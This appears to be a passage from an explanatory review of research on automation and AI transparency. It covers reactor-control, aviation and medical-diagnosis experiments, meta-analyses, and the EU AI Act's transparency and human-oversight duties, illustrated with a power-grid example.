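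Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when messages to crews included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. This suggests that giving the reason helped, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because crews rated their own awareness. They used a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. In another study covered by the review, the same questionnaire showed no benefit from transparency, while direct questions about the situation did.

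In the third experiment, the agent started the reactor from cold. In one condition, crews had to work out the agent's progress from plant readings. In the other, they also had dedicated screens showing which part of the sequence the agent was carrying out, its past and present activities, its upcoming actions and any alerts. In SAT model terms, the screens gave a fairly full account of the agent's goals and current state.

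The extra screens did not improve awareness, workload or the crews' success in meeting their goals. Crews with them noticed fewer abnormal plant readings and made fewer checks of system information, whereas transparency had increased both in the first two experiments. These decreases are a serious drawback if the crew is there to catch the agent's mistakes.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews had trouble watching the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention. Alternatively, crews who could see the agent working through its list may have felt less need to check the plant, which would fit the expected-value account from the vehicle experiments. Designers could address divided attention by moving the agent's information onto the plant displays, but a better layout might make little difference if crews checked less because they felt reassured.

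The experiments do not show which change caused the reversal, because the automation became more capable at the same time as information about it moved from beside the equipment to separate screens. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to bring the expected benefits for component automation, but warn against assuming the same for agents. A useful next experiment would keep the agent and display its activity beside the valves and pumps it operates.

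Where the agent's progress is displayed may matter because the agent's report can differ from what has happened in the plant. The screen might show the step "open valve" as complete when the valve has stuck. Only the valve's position or the flow through the pipe shows whether the step succeeded. Placing these readings next to the agent's progress would let the crew notice a conflict without searching for it.

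The third experiment may be more relevant to future control rooms. Skraaning and colleagues describe work at Idaho National Laboratory on systems that diagnose faults and recommend actions, and on computer-based procedures that track which step the operator is on and confirm that the operator is working on the right equipment. Both leave more to the operator than the agent did, but they involve the plant's procedures as well as its components. How much operators need to know about the logic behind these systems was still an open question in 2020.

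In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) gave 24 chemical engineering students a plant maintenance task. They judged whether a hydraulic component needed replacing immediately, later or not at all, with advice from a machine-learning model trained on sensor data. The displays explained the advice with a graph of how much each measurement had contributed, with decision rules, or with both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that the explanations improved the students' performance, reliance, trust or workload. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though it was less likely to miss a large one.

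### Pilots

In one experiment in the 2022 review, airline pilots acted as ground staff and used an automated planner to find other landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their destinations. The pilots did less to verify the planner's plans when it gave more explanation. Less checking could save time if the plans were good, but it would also let more bad plans through.

A more recent study with working pilots found that transparency had disadvantages even for understanding. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once in a computer test. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could relieve them of a task. The display showed the automation's state and reasons in only some sessions. The researchers also varied whether the aviator chose to hand over a task or the automation took it over on its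 own.

The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at multitasking and monitoring the system. With the opaque display, they understood the situation better and were better at anticipating what would happen next. Choosing when to hand over a task also helped them keep track of the situation. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handovers, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the extra information by default and providing it selectively or on request.

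This seems to contradict the navigator experiment, where transparency improved awareness without increasing workload. The tasks may explain the difference. The navigators' job was to interpret the system, so they needed information about it. The aviators had four other tasks, and the display competed with them for attention, as the separate screens may have done in the reactor simulator. The aviators were also using a general test battery, where their flying experience may have helped less than it would in a helicopter.

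The recommendation to use opaque displays does not support hidden automation like MCAS. A pilot who voluntarily hands over a task knows that the automation exists and what it is doing. The opaque display omitted a running account of the automation's state and reasons.

Providing detail on request is also risky, because an operator may not ask when the automation is wrong. In the vehicle experiments, letting students choose the detail did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

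### Three attempts to pool the evidence

Single experiments can differ by chance, so several researchers have combined the results of many. They reached different conclusions.

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experimental studies of transparency in safety-critical fields, selected from 1,714 search results and published between 2000 and the start of 2021. About half were military. Six had people respond to proposals, five had people supervise automation and step in when necessary, and six only had people monitor it. Most of the benefits appeared in the first two groups. Three of the studies with proposals found that transparency improved both the acceptance of right proposals and the rejection of wrong ones. Only four of the 17 studies used people with relevant experience, and in two of those four they were ordinary car drivers.

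Sargent, Walter and Wickens reviewed 81 studies in 2023 and analysed part of the evidence statistically. Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, report that in this analysis transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate on average, though they call the gain in accuracy large in one passage and small to medium in another. In the same analysis, transparency improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

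In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi identified 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. One analysis combined ten of them, which compared displays with and without an additional type of information. Rajabiyazdi concludes that these ten do not show that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies.

| | Studies | Method | Result for performance |
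|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Compared the findings without averaging them | Benefits for people judging proposals or supervising; unclear for monitoring |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Review with some statistical averages | Faster and more accurate |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 | Statistical average | No reliable gain |

Rajabiyazdi's result conflicts with the confident claim that transparency generally improves performance, and Rajabiyazdi argues that there is little evidence for it as a general principle. The result does not show that transparency has no effect, because an average based on ten studies can be too uncertain to distinguish a benefit from none, especially if the studies vary a lot.

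### How the same literature can give different answers

The reviews disagree partly because they included different experiments. Rajabiyazdi required randomised trials and grouped them by how much information the transparent display added. Van de Merwe and colleagues required a safety-critical setting and excluded studies that measured only trust or usability. Strict criteria allow a fairer comparison but leave fewer studies. Including more studies makes the average more precise, but it may combine results that aren't comparable.

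The researchers also counted different things as transparency. Sargent and colleagues included raw data, confidence figures and instructions about how an aid works. Under that definition, both experiments with Caskade tested transparency, although one used an explanation before the session and the other a number on the screen. Rajabiyazdi's comparison measured the effect of adding one type of information, whether the display started with none or already had several, although the first type may help an operator much more than the fifth.

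Differences in what counts as better performance may matter most for safety. Suppose an aid recommends one of two options and is right on 90 decisions out of 100. With the old display, operators accept 80 per cent of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. They accept 72 of the 90 right recommendations and reject 2 of the 10 wrong ones, which gives 74 correct decisions. A new display leads them to accept 90 per cent of the advice, again whether it is right or wrong. They now accept 81 right recommendations and reject 1 wrong one, which gives 82 correct decisions. Accuracy has risen by eight points, but the operators catch half as many of the aid's errors.

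Some of the gain that Sargent and colleagues found could have arisen in this way, since transparency increased both accuracy and dependence on automation. In the first Caskade experiment, for example, students who complied more had higher total scores, even though the students as a group could barely tell right advice from wrong. To find out whether a display helps people verify advice, a meta-analysis would have to average the correct rejection rate separately, and many experiments do not report it.

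Measures of trust don't fill this gap. Of Rajabiyazdi's 46 experiments, 38 measured trust and fewer measured performance. In the first Caskade experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed the aid. A display could make operators report more suitable levels of trust without changing much of what they accept.

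Missing results are a problem for all three. Journals may be less likely to publish an experiment that found no difference, which would make transparency look better than it is. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this bias in 2023, and reported that many papers left out figures needed to calculate an average. Van de Merwe and colleagues had the same problem, so they compared the findings without calculating an overall effect. Their method also gives a study with 10 participants about as much weight as one with 176.

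Finally, the effect of transparency may actually differ between people and systems. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that more information helped participants with good control of their attention to use automation more accurately, but did not help those with weaker control. Reactor crews benefited from seeing what individual components were doing but not from seeing what an agent was doing. Findings on whether AI explanations improve people's decisions are also inconsistent, according to Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026).

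If the effects differ this much, even a reliable average would be of limited use to someone buying a new system. Suppose the true effects on performance followed a bell curve across systems, with an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations and a standard deviation of 0.4 between systems. Transparency would then make performance worse on nearly one system in four. Rajabiyazdi proposes reporting the average together with a prediction interval, the range in which the effect on a new system is likely to fall. A shipping company or power plant could narrow that range by trying the display on its own crews, with their usual workload and some wrong advice mixed in.

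## Medical diagnosis: explanations that clinicians can or cannot check

Clinicians use AI to read scans and suggest diagnoses, and regulators treat much of this software as a medical device. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued joint principles on what people should know about such devices. The MHRA's edition, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is "clearly communicated to relevant audiences". This includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached an output. Explainability is how well that logic can be explained in a way a person can understand.

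The regulators treat explainability as one aspect of transparency. A device that nobody can explain could therefore still be fairly transparent if its maker clearly communicates how well it performs and where it fails. Their definition is one of the broad ones, like that of Germany's BSI, because it covers transparency to patients, administrators and insurers as well as clinicians.

Some of the advice is closer to an operator's needs. The regulators suggest telling users about known biases, ways the device can fail and patient groups under-represented in the training data, and showing on-screen warnings at high-risk steps. They also expect access to the device's logic to help people "critically assess the device and its output", though a large trial had already cast doubt on whether clinicians behave that way.

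### Heat maps and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

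The clinicians judged two patients without AI and six with an AI's ratings. For three of the six, the researchers used a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three they used one deliberately trained to be biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

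Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or took away.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered accuracy by about eleven points without the heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. This difference of about two points was not statistically significant, and the true effect of the heat maps could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 2.7 points and a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives no good reason to expect one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency. This is misleading, because accuracy dropped further without the heat maps.

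Some of the heat maps made the model's fault plain by highlighting bones instead of lungs. The model was picking up signs of age such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour thought this was difficult for clinicians because they have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who has never seen such a map go wrong may mistake a highlighted collarbone for an imprecise outline of the lung.

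A smaller study suggests that heat maps add little even when the AI is helpful. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Radiologists still ask for these displays. One interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that the heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw", although the biased model would have boosted that confidence too.

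### A heat map and a blood test

Fok and Weld argue that such results occur because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but do not let a person check whether the answer is right. They reviewed 29 decision tasks from published experiments to see whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In five tasks the explanation allowed checking, and all five showed this gain. In the other 24 it did not. Three of those also showed a gain, but Fok and Weld could not credit it to the explanation because people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

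The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test because Fok and Weld judged for themselves, after the results were published, which explanations allowed checking. Only one of the 29 tasks, choosing treatment for sepsis, was medical.

Suppose an AI attributes a patient's breathlessness to heart failure, and the display colours the lower parts of both lungs on the X-ray to show which areas influenced the AI's output. Fluid from heart failure and an infection can both appear there, so the colours might look the same if the diagnosis were wrong. To check the diagnosis, the doctor has to read the X-ray from scratch, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

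Suppose the display instead shows "BNP 1,900, this morning" and links to the laboratory record. BNP is a hormone that the heart releases under strain, and a level below 100 picograms per millilitre makes heart failure unlikely. The doctor can check in a few seconds whether the number is correct, recent and from the right patient. If the AI has picked up last year's result and today's is 60, the doctor can see that its main evidence for heart failure is wrong, which no heat map would have revealed.

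A high BNP result doesn't prove that a patient has heart failure, because kidney failure also raises BNP. A doctor who confirms the number in a patient on dialysis has therefore verified the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. Checking a laboratory value comes closest to confirming a diagnosis when the value practically defines the condition, as with a dangerously high level of potassium. Even then, the laboratory may need to rule out a damaged sample.

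A picture can also show clinicians where to check an AI's answer, if it is precise enough. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, ophthalmologists looked for early eye damage from diabetes. The display drew up to 12 small boxes around the patches of the retina that had contributed most to the AI's answer, and a specialist can inspect each patch for signs of disease. The researchers warned the ophthalmologists that some boxes might contain only healthy tissue. The study is too small to be strong evidence, because only six ophthalmologists took part and three of them were co-authors.

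### How cheap a check has to be

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measured how the effort of checking affects people's acceptance of wrong advice. Across five experiments, 731 online participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent. The AI's explanation was a line from the start to the recommended exit, and the line ran through a wall when the advice was wrong.

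In small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where the line saved the most work, people who saw it accepted wrong advice less often.

Other participants got the same route in words ("left, up, right"). They could have checked the whole route, but they accepted about as much wrong advice as people who had no explanation. When the researchers instead turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people more careful, as the expected-value account from the vehicle experiments predicts.

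These results support Fok and Weld but make their condition stricter. An explanation that lets people check the AI's answer may not help if the check is tedious. Explanations seem to help most when the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. A hospital might therefore benefit more from a display that helps doctors confirm a rare diagnosis than from one that explains an obvious fracture.

Wrong answers are harder to detect from explanations in medicine than in the maze study, where Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. A heat map that highlights bone shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but the patient may still have pneumonia. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to medicine, where the stakes are higher and explanations are less perfect.

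### Language models that give reasons and sources

Language models can write out their reasoning, which might be easier to check than a coloured X-ray. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

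Radiologists who saw the reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI, and 7 points higher than that of the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The figures for how often people followed the advice support this only in part. (The ranges arise because some diagnoses came with a correct explanation and others with a faulty one.)

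| What the radiologists saw | Model's diagnosis right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed wrong advice much less often than those who saw the ranked list, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. But they followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. They did better than the bare-diagnosis group because they accepted more of the right advice and because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The 30 per cent figure is also based on only the 4 cases out of 20 that the model got wrong.

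The benefit of the reasoning disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which the model was equally accurate in every format. They point out that this removes the cases where the AI's help mattered most, and the benefit remained when they adjusted statistically for the model's accuracy. The reasoning seems to have made the advice more useful on average, but it is much less certain whether it helps radiologists catch errors they would otherwise miss.

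*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same split. Adding explanations in words raised acceptance of correct advice from 70 to 75 per cent. People overrode 40 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 38 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians can check an AI system's answer against the sources it cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right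 ones to wrong ones.

The passages helped indicate whether CORA was right. Its answer was correct 93 per cent of the time on questions where most of the physicians who rated the passages thought at least one supported it, compared with 66 per cent on the other questions. The danger was that a passage sometimes seemed to support a wrong answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

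Those answers were wrong, so no passage could have proved them. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact that decides the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. Similarly, a doctor could find a genuine BNP result in the laboratory record but overlook the kidney failure.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated them more generously. The researchers also told them not to consult anything else, although in a clinic they could have opened the full guideline. A stronger experiment would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it.

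The newer displays brought larger average gains than those in the 2023 trial, though the tasks were different and the models were better. Wrong advice remains a problem. Neither trial with language models showed the joint gain that Fok and Weld look for, since GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists and the physicians did not exceed CORA's own accuracy.

### Experience, and advice that stays silent

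Experienced clinicians are somewhat harder to mislead, probably because they know more to check an answer against. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports a similar difference in dermatology, where explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians resisted more of its wrong advice.

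Another way to protect clinicians from wrong advice is to withhold it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who had to treat patients with respiratory failure. On the decisions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent of the time when they saw the model's wrong ratings. Replacing those ratings with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy.

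But the clinicians then failed to give necessary treatment more often than they had without any AI. They may have taken a hidden rating to mean that nothing was wrong, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which ratings to hide, whereas a hospital's AI would have to estimate which of its own ratings were wrong.

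### Proven performance or reasons for each case

Some people think the search for better explanations is misguided. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still debate how lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use both because trials and long experience show that they work. On this view, a hospital should ask for the same kind of evidence about an AI, and an accurate model that nobody can explain is better than a less accurate one that gives reasons. Clinicians in focus groups for *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* also raised this possibility, and some noted that doctors cannot always fully explain their own decisions.

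Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, which is a good argument against insisting that clinicians understand how an AI system reaches a diagnosis. They still need to verify the diagnosis, however. A doctor who prescribes lithium orders regular blood tests, watches how the patient responds, and can change the dose or stop the drug. An AI's diagnosis may offer no such feedback until the patient has already had the wrong treatment.

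Validation tests a model's accuracy on many patients, but it doesn't show which patients the model will get wrong. Fok and Weld note that someone who defers to an AI purely because of its past performance cannot do better than the AI. If a model is right on 950 of 1,000 scans, a doctor who always agrees with it will make the same 50 mistakes.

Overriding the model on a hunch could easily be worse. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, and mistakes in either direction do equal harm. The doctor then gains from overriding the AI only if more than half of the overrides fall on its mistakes, which make up just 5 per cent of its answers. A warning sign has to be very telling to reach that level:

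| Warning sign | Appears in the 50 wrong answers | Appears in the 950 right answers | Chance that the AI is wrong when it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking heat map | 20 | 95 | 20 in 115, or 17% |
| Contradictory blood test | 20 | 10 | 20 in 30, or 67% |

These invented figures show why a doctor might sensibly follow an accurate model despite a strange heat map. The map would be a reason to order another test, whereas the contradictory blood test would justify rejecting the diagnosis. Both signs appear in the same number of wrong answers, but the blood test is more useful because it rarely raises a false alarm.

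Validation and case-by-case checks also catch different kinds of mistake. The model that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia made the same mistake consistently, so its makers could have found it by testing the model on patients over 80 without pneumonia. That would have been far more reliable than relying on busy clinicians to notice highlighted bones. But if someone swaps two patients' blood samples, even a thoroughly validated model can give a wrong answer, and only a check on that patient will reveal it.

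How much explanation a hospital needs from an AI system depends partly on how it will use the output. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a systematic review which found that accurate but opaque AI can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a full justification. An unexplained screening result usually leads to a second test that checks it, but an unexplained recommendation to operate may lead straight to surgery.

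## The EU AI Act: transparency as a legal duty towards those who use the system

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes transparency a legal duty for suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as recognising people at a distance or keeping the electricity supply safe. The Act, as amended in 2026, defines 70 terms but not transparency, so readers have to infer its meaning from the high-risk rules. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

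### Who receives the information

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system professionally. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines "operator" to cover both, along with product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The Austrian regulator RTR lists the same six actors and points out that "users" are not among them. An engineer in a power-grid control room is usually none of the six, because the grid company is the deployer and the engineer acts on its behalf.

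The main transparency rule, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, is therefore a duty towards the company that deploys the system. Providers must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions they can understand. A company could receive all of this without passing the instructions on to the people who operate the system.

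Two other articles deal with human oversight. *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to understand, monitor, override and stop it. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

### What the two lists contain

Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain, and Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do. The table sorts the items in both lists by whether they would help an operator understand a decision, verify it, or do neither.

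| Requirement | What it serves |
|---|---|
| **Instructions (Article 13)** | |
| Provider's identity and contact details | Neither |
| Intended purpose | Understanding |
| Expected accuracy, and circumstances that could affect it | Verification, indirectly |
| Circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or rights | Verification, indirectly |
| The system's ability to supply information that explains its output | Understanding |
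| Performance for particular groups of people | Verification, indirectly |
| Specifications for input data, or facts about the training data | Verification, indirectly |
| Help with interpreting the output | Understanding |
| Changes that the provider planned in advance | Understanding |
| Oversight measures, including aids to interpretation | Mainly understanding |
| Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | Neither |
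| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | Mostly neither, because people use logs later |
| **Overseers' abilities (Article 14)** | |
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | Understanding |
| Monitor its operation and detect anomalies | Verification |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Neither |
| Interpret its output correctly | Understanding |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Neither |
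| Stop it safely | Neither |

The items marked "indirectly" help an operator judge when to doubt the system's advice. If the provider warns in the instructions that accuracy falls during ice storms, an engineer has reason to check the advice more carefully then, but still needs evidence about the case at hand. Several of these items are also conditional. The provider has to describe performance for particular groups or the input data only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

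The duty to let overseers detect anomalies comes closest to requiring verification. But it may not cover a system that works as designed on false information, as MCAS did when a faulty vane indicated that the nose was too high.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on AI. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since reminding people to check carefully did not help them in the vehicle-planning experiments. The powers to override and stop the system are essential, but an engineer who cannot tell good advice from bad may use them at the wrong moment.

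The word "appropriately" in Article 13 might imply some means of checking outputs, since a company that acts on a wrong output because nobody could tell it was wrong has hardly used it appropriately. The article also ties the necessary degree of transparency to the other duties of providers and deployers, which include monitoring the system in use. But a company can monitor a system without verifying each decision. It might discover in March that 5 per cent of January's advice was wrong, which would be useful for the future but too late for the people who acted on that advice.

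Neither list includes the time available to act, but Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A regulator could argue that a ten-minute deadline is part of the context, and that a display that takes fifteen minutes to understand fails the requirement.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 explicitly requires verification in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database of photographs. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

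If two reviewers make mistakes independently and each wrongly confirms 30 out of 100 false matches, both will confirm only 9 of the 100. However, the second reviewer also reduces the number of true matches confirmed. If each reviewer confirms 90 out of 100 true matches, both will confirm only 81.

The protection is weaker if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may both be misled by the same resemblance, and in the worst case they would still confirm 30 of the false matches. The Act requires them to check separately but does not specify what evidence they should use. Checking an identity document or a second photograph would probably help more than looking at the first photograph again.

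Article 12 of the EU AI Act, on record-keeping, requires these systems to log the image or other data that produced a match, the database searched, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could therefore find out who confirmed a false match, but not necessarily how carefully they checked it.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields could lead to a wrongful arrest. There is no similar rule for the electricity supply, where a second engineer might be harder to find in time.

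### Does a power-grid adviser count as high-risk?

Suppose an AI system monitors a city's electricity supply and recommends emergency measures to an engineer. The city is using 900 megawatts. A local power station supplies 450, and the rest comes through one long-distance line that can safely carry 500. The meter on the line reads 620, so the AI recommends disconnecting 120 megawatts of demand within ten minutes, before the line overheats. At one kilowatt per home, that would leave 120,000 homes without power.

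The meter is wrong. If the city uses 900 megawatts and the power station supplies 450, the line must be carrying about 450, which is within its limit. An engineer who can see those two figures can check the advice with one subtraction.

Whether the Act requires anything of this system depends first on whether it is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines safety components to include those intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and those whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Recital 55*, in the Act's introductory text, adds that safety components of infrastructure are systems that directly protect the infrastructure,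 or people and property.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* count an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdowns. But they exclude an AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, and another that warns the control centre of a likely outage so that staff can switch loads. The city's system resembles all three examples, so they don't settle whether it is high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the draft test for infrastructure "a narrow gateway".

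Part of the Commission's reasoning seems circular. If an AI falls outside the high-risk class because an operator checks its output, Articles 13 and 14 do not require the provider to give that operator the means to check it. The Commission also argues, correctly, that a false warning does not itself cause an outage, but an engineer who believes the warning may disconnect 120,000 homes. If the system misses a real overload, staff who rely on it may take no precautions.

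These examples could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), the companion guidance for products, describes the guidelines as drafts for public comment. The guidelines appeared in May, two months before the amended definition became law. A clearer test would be based on how much staff are likely to depend on the system in practice and what would happen if it were wrong.

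### The duties in the control room

If the system is high-risk, the provider has to state its expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. A careful provider would warn that a faulty line meter can produce a false overload. The provider also has to supply an interface that lets the engineer interpret the recommendation, reject it and stop the system.

An engineer whose screen shows the reading of 620, the limit of 500 and the reason for the recommendation could understand the advice and still cut off the homes by mistake. The city's demand and the power station's output would make the advice easy to verify, but neither article clearly requires the screen to show them, so a screen without them might seem to comply. The best legal argument for including them is that the engineer could not otherwise detect the anomaly in time.

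Article 26 also requires the grid company to use the system according to the instructions and to ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. That wording fits a collection of data better than the readings from a single meter, so it is unclear whether a broken meter would put the company in breach. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

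It must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A needless two-hour power cut might not qualify if supply returned to normal and nobody was badly hurt, although it would be strong evidence that the engineer could not verify the system's advice.

Logs would help the company and the authorities find out what happened. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, to help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months under Article 26. Neither article specifically requires a record of what appeared on the engineer's screen, which an inquiry would need to judge the engineer fairly.

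The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people ask a deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision. It covers the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as university admissions, except critical infrastructure. A household that the grid company disconnected because of an AI system would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article.

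The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would make deployers more accountable to the people affected but would not help the operator.

### Article 50 concerns a different kind of transparency

The Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) uses the heading "Transparency Obligations" for Article 50, not Article 13. Article 50 covers systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, and requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificially generated. This is meant to prevent people from mistaking a machine for a person or a fabricated picture for a photograph.

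An engineer in a control room already knows which recommendations come from an AI. Labelling them as AI-generated would not show how the AI reached them or whether a meter was faulty. A company could therefore comply fully with Article 50 without giving its operators anything that helps them judge a decision.

The difference is easy to miss in news about the Act. In *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, Piñeiro (2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on the Act's transparency obligations on 20 July 2026, shortly before those obligations began to apply. The guidelines concern Article 50, and the duties that would help the grid engineer will not apply for more than a year.

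### When the duties apply

The 2026 amendment left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 86 unchanged but moved the dates for most of them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 50 and 86 |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 for the listed uses, including biometric identification and electricity supply |
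| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

*AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028.

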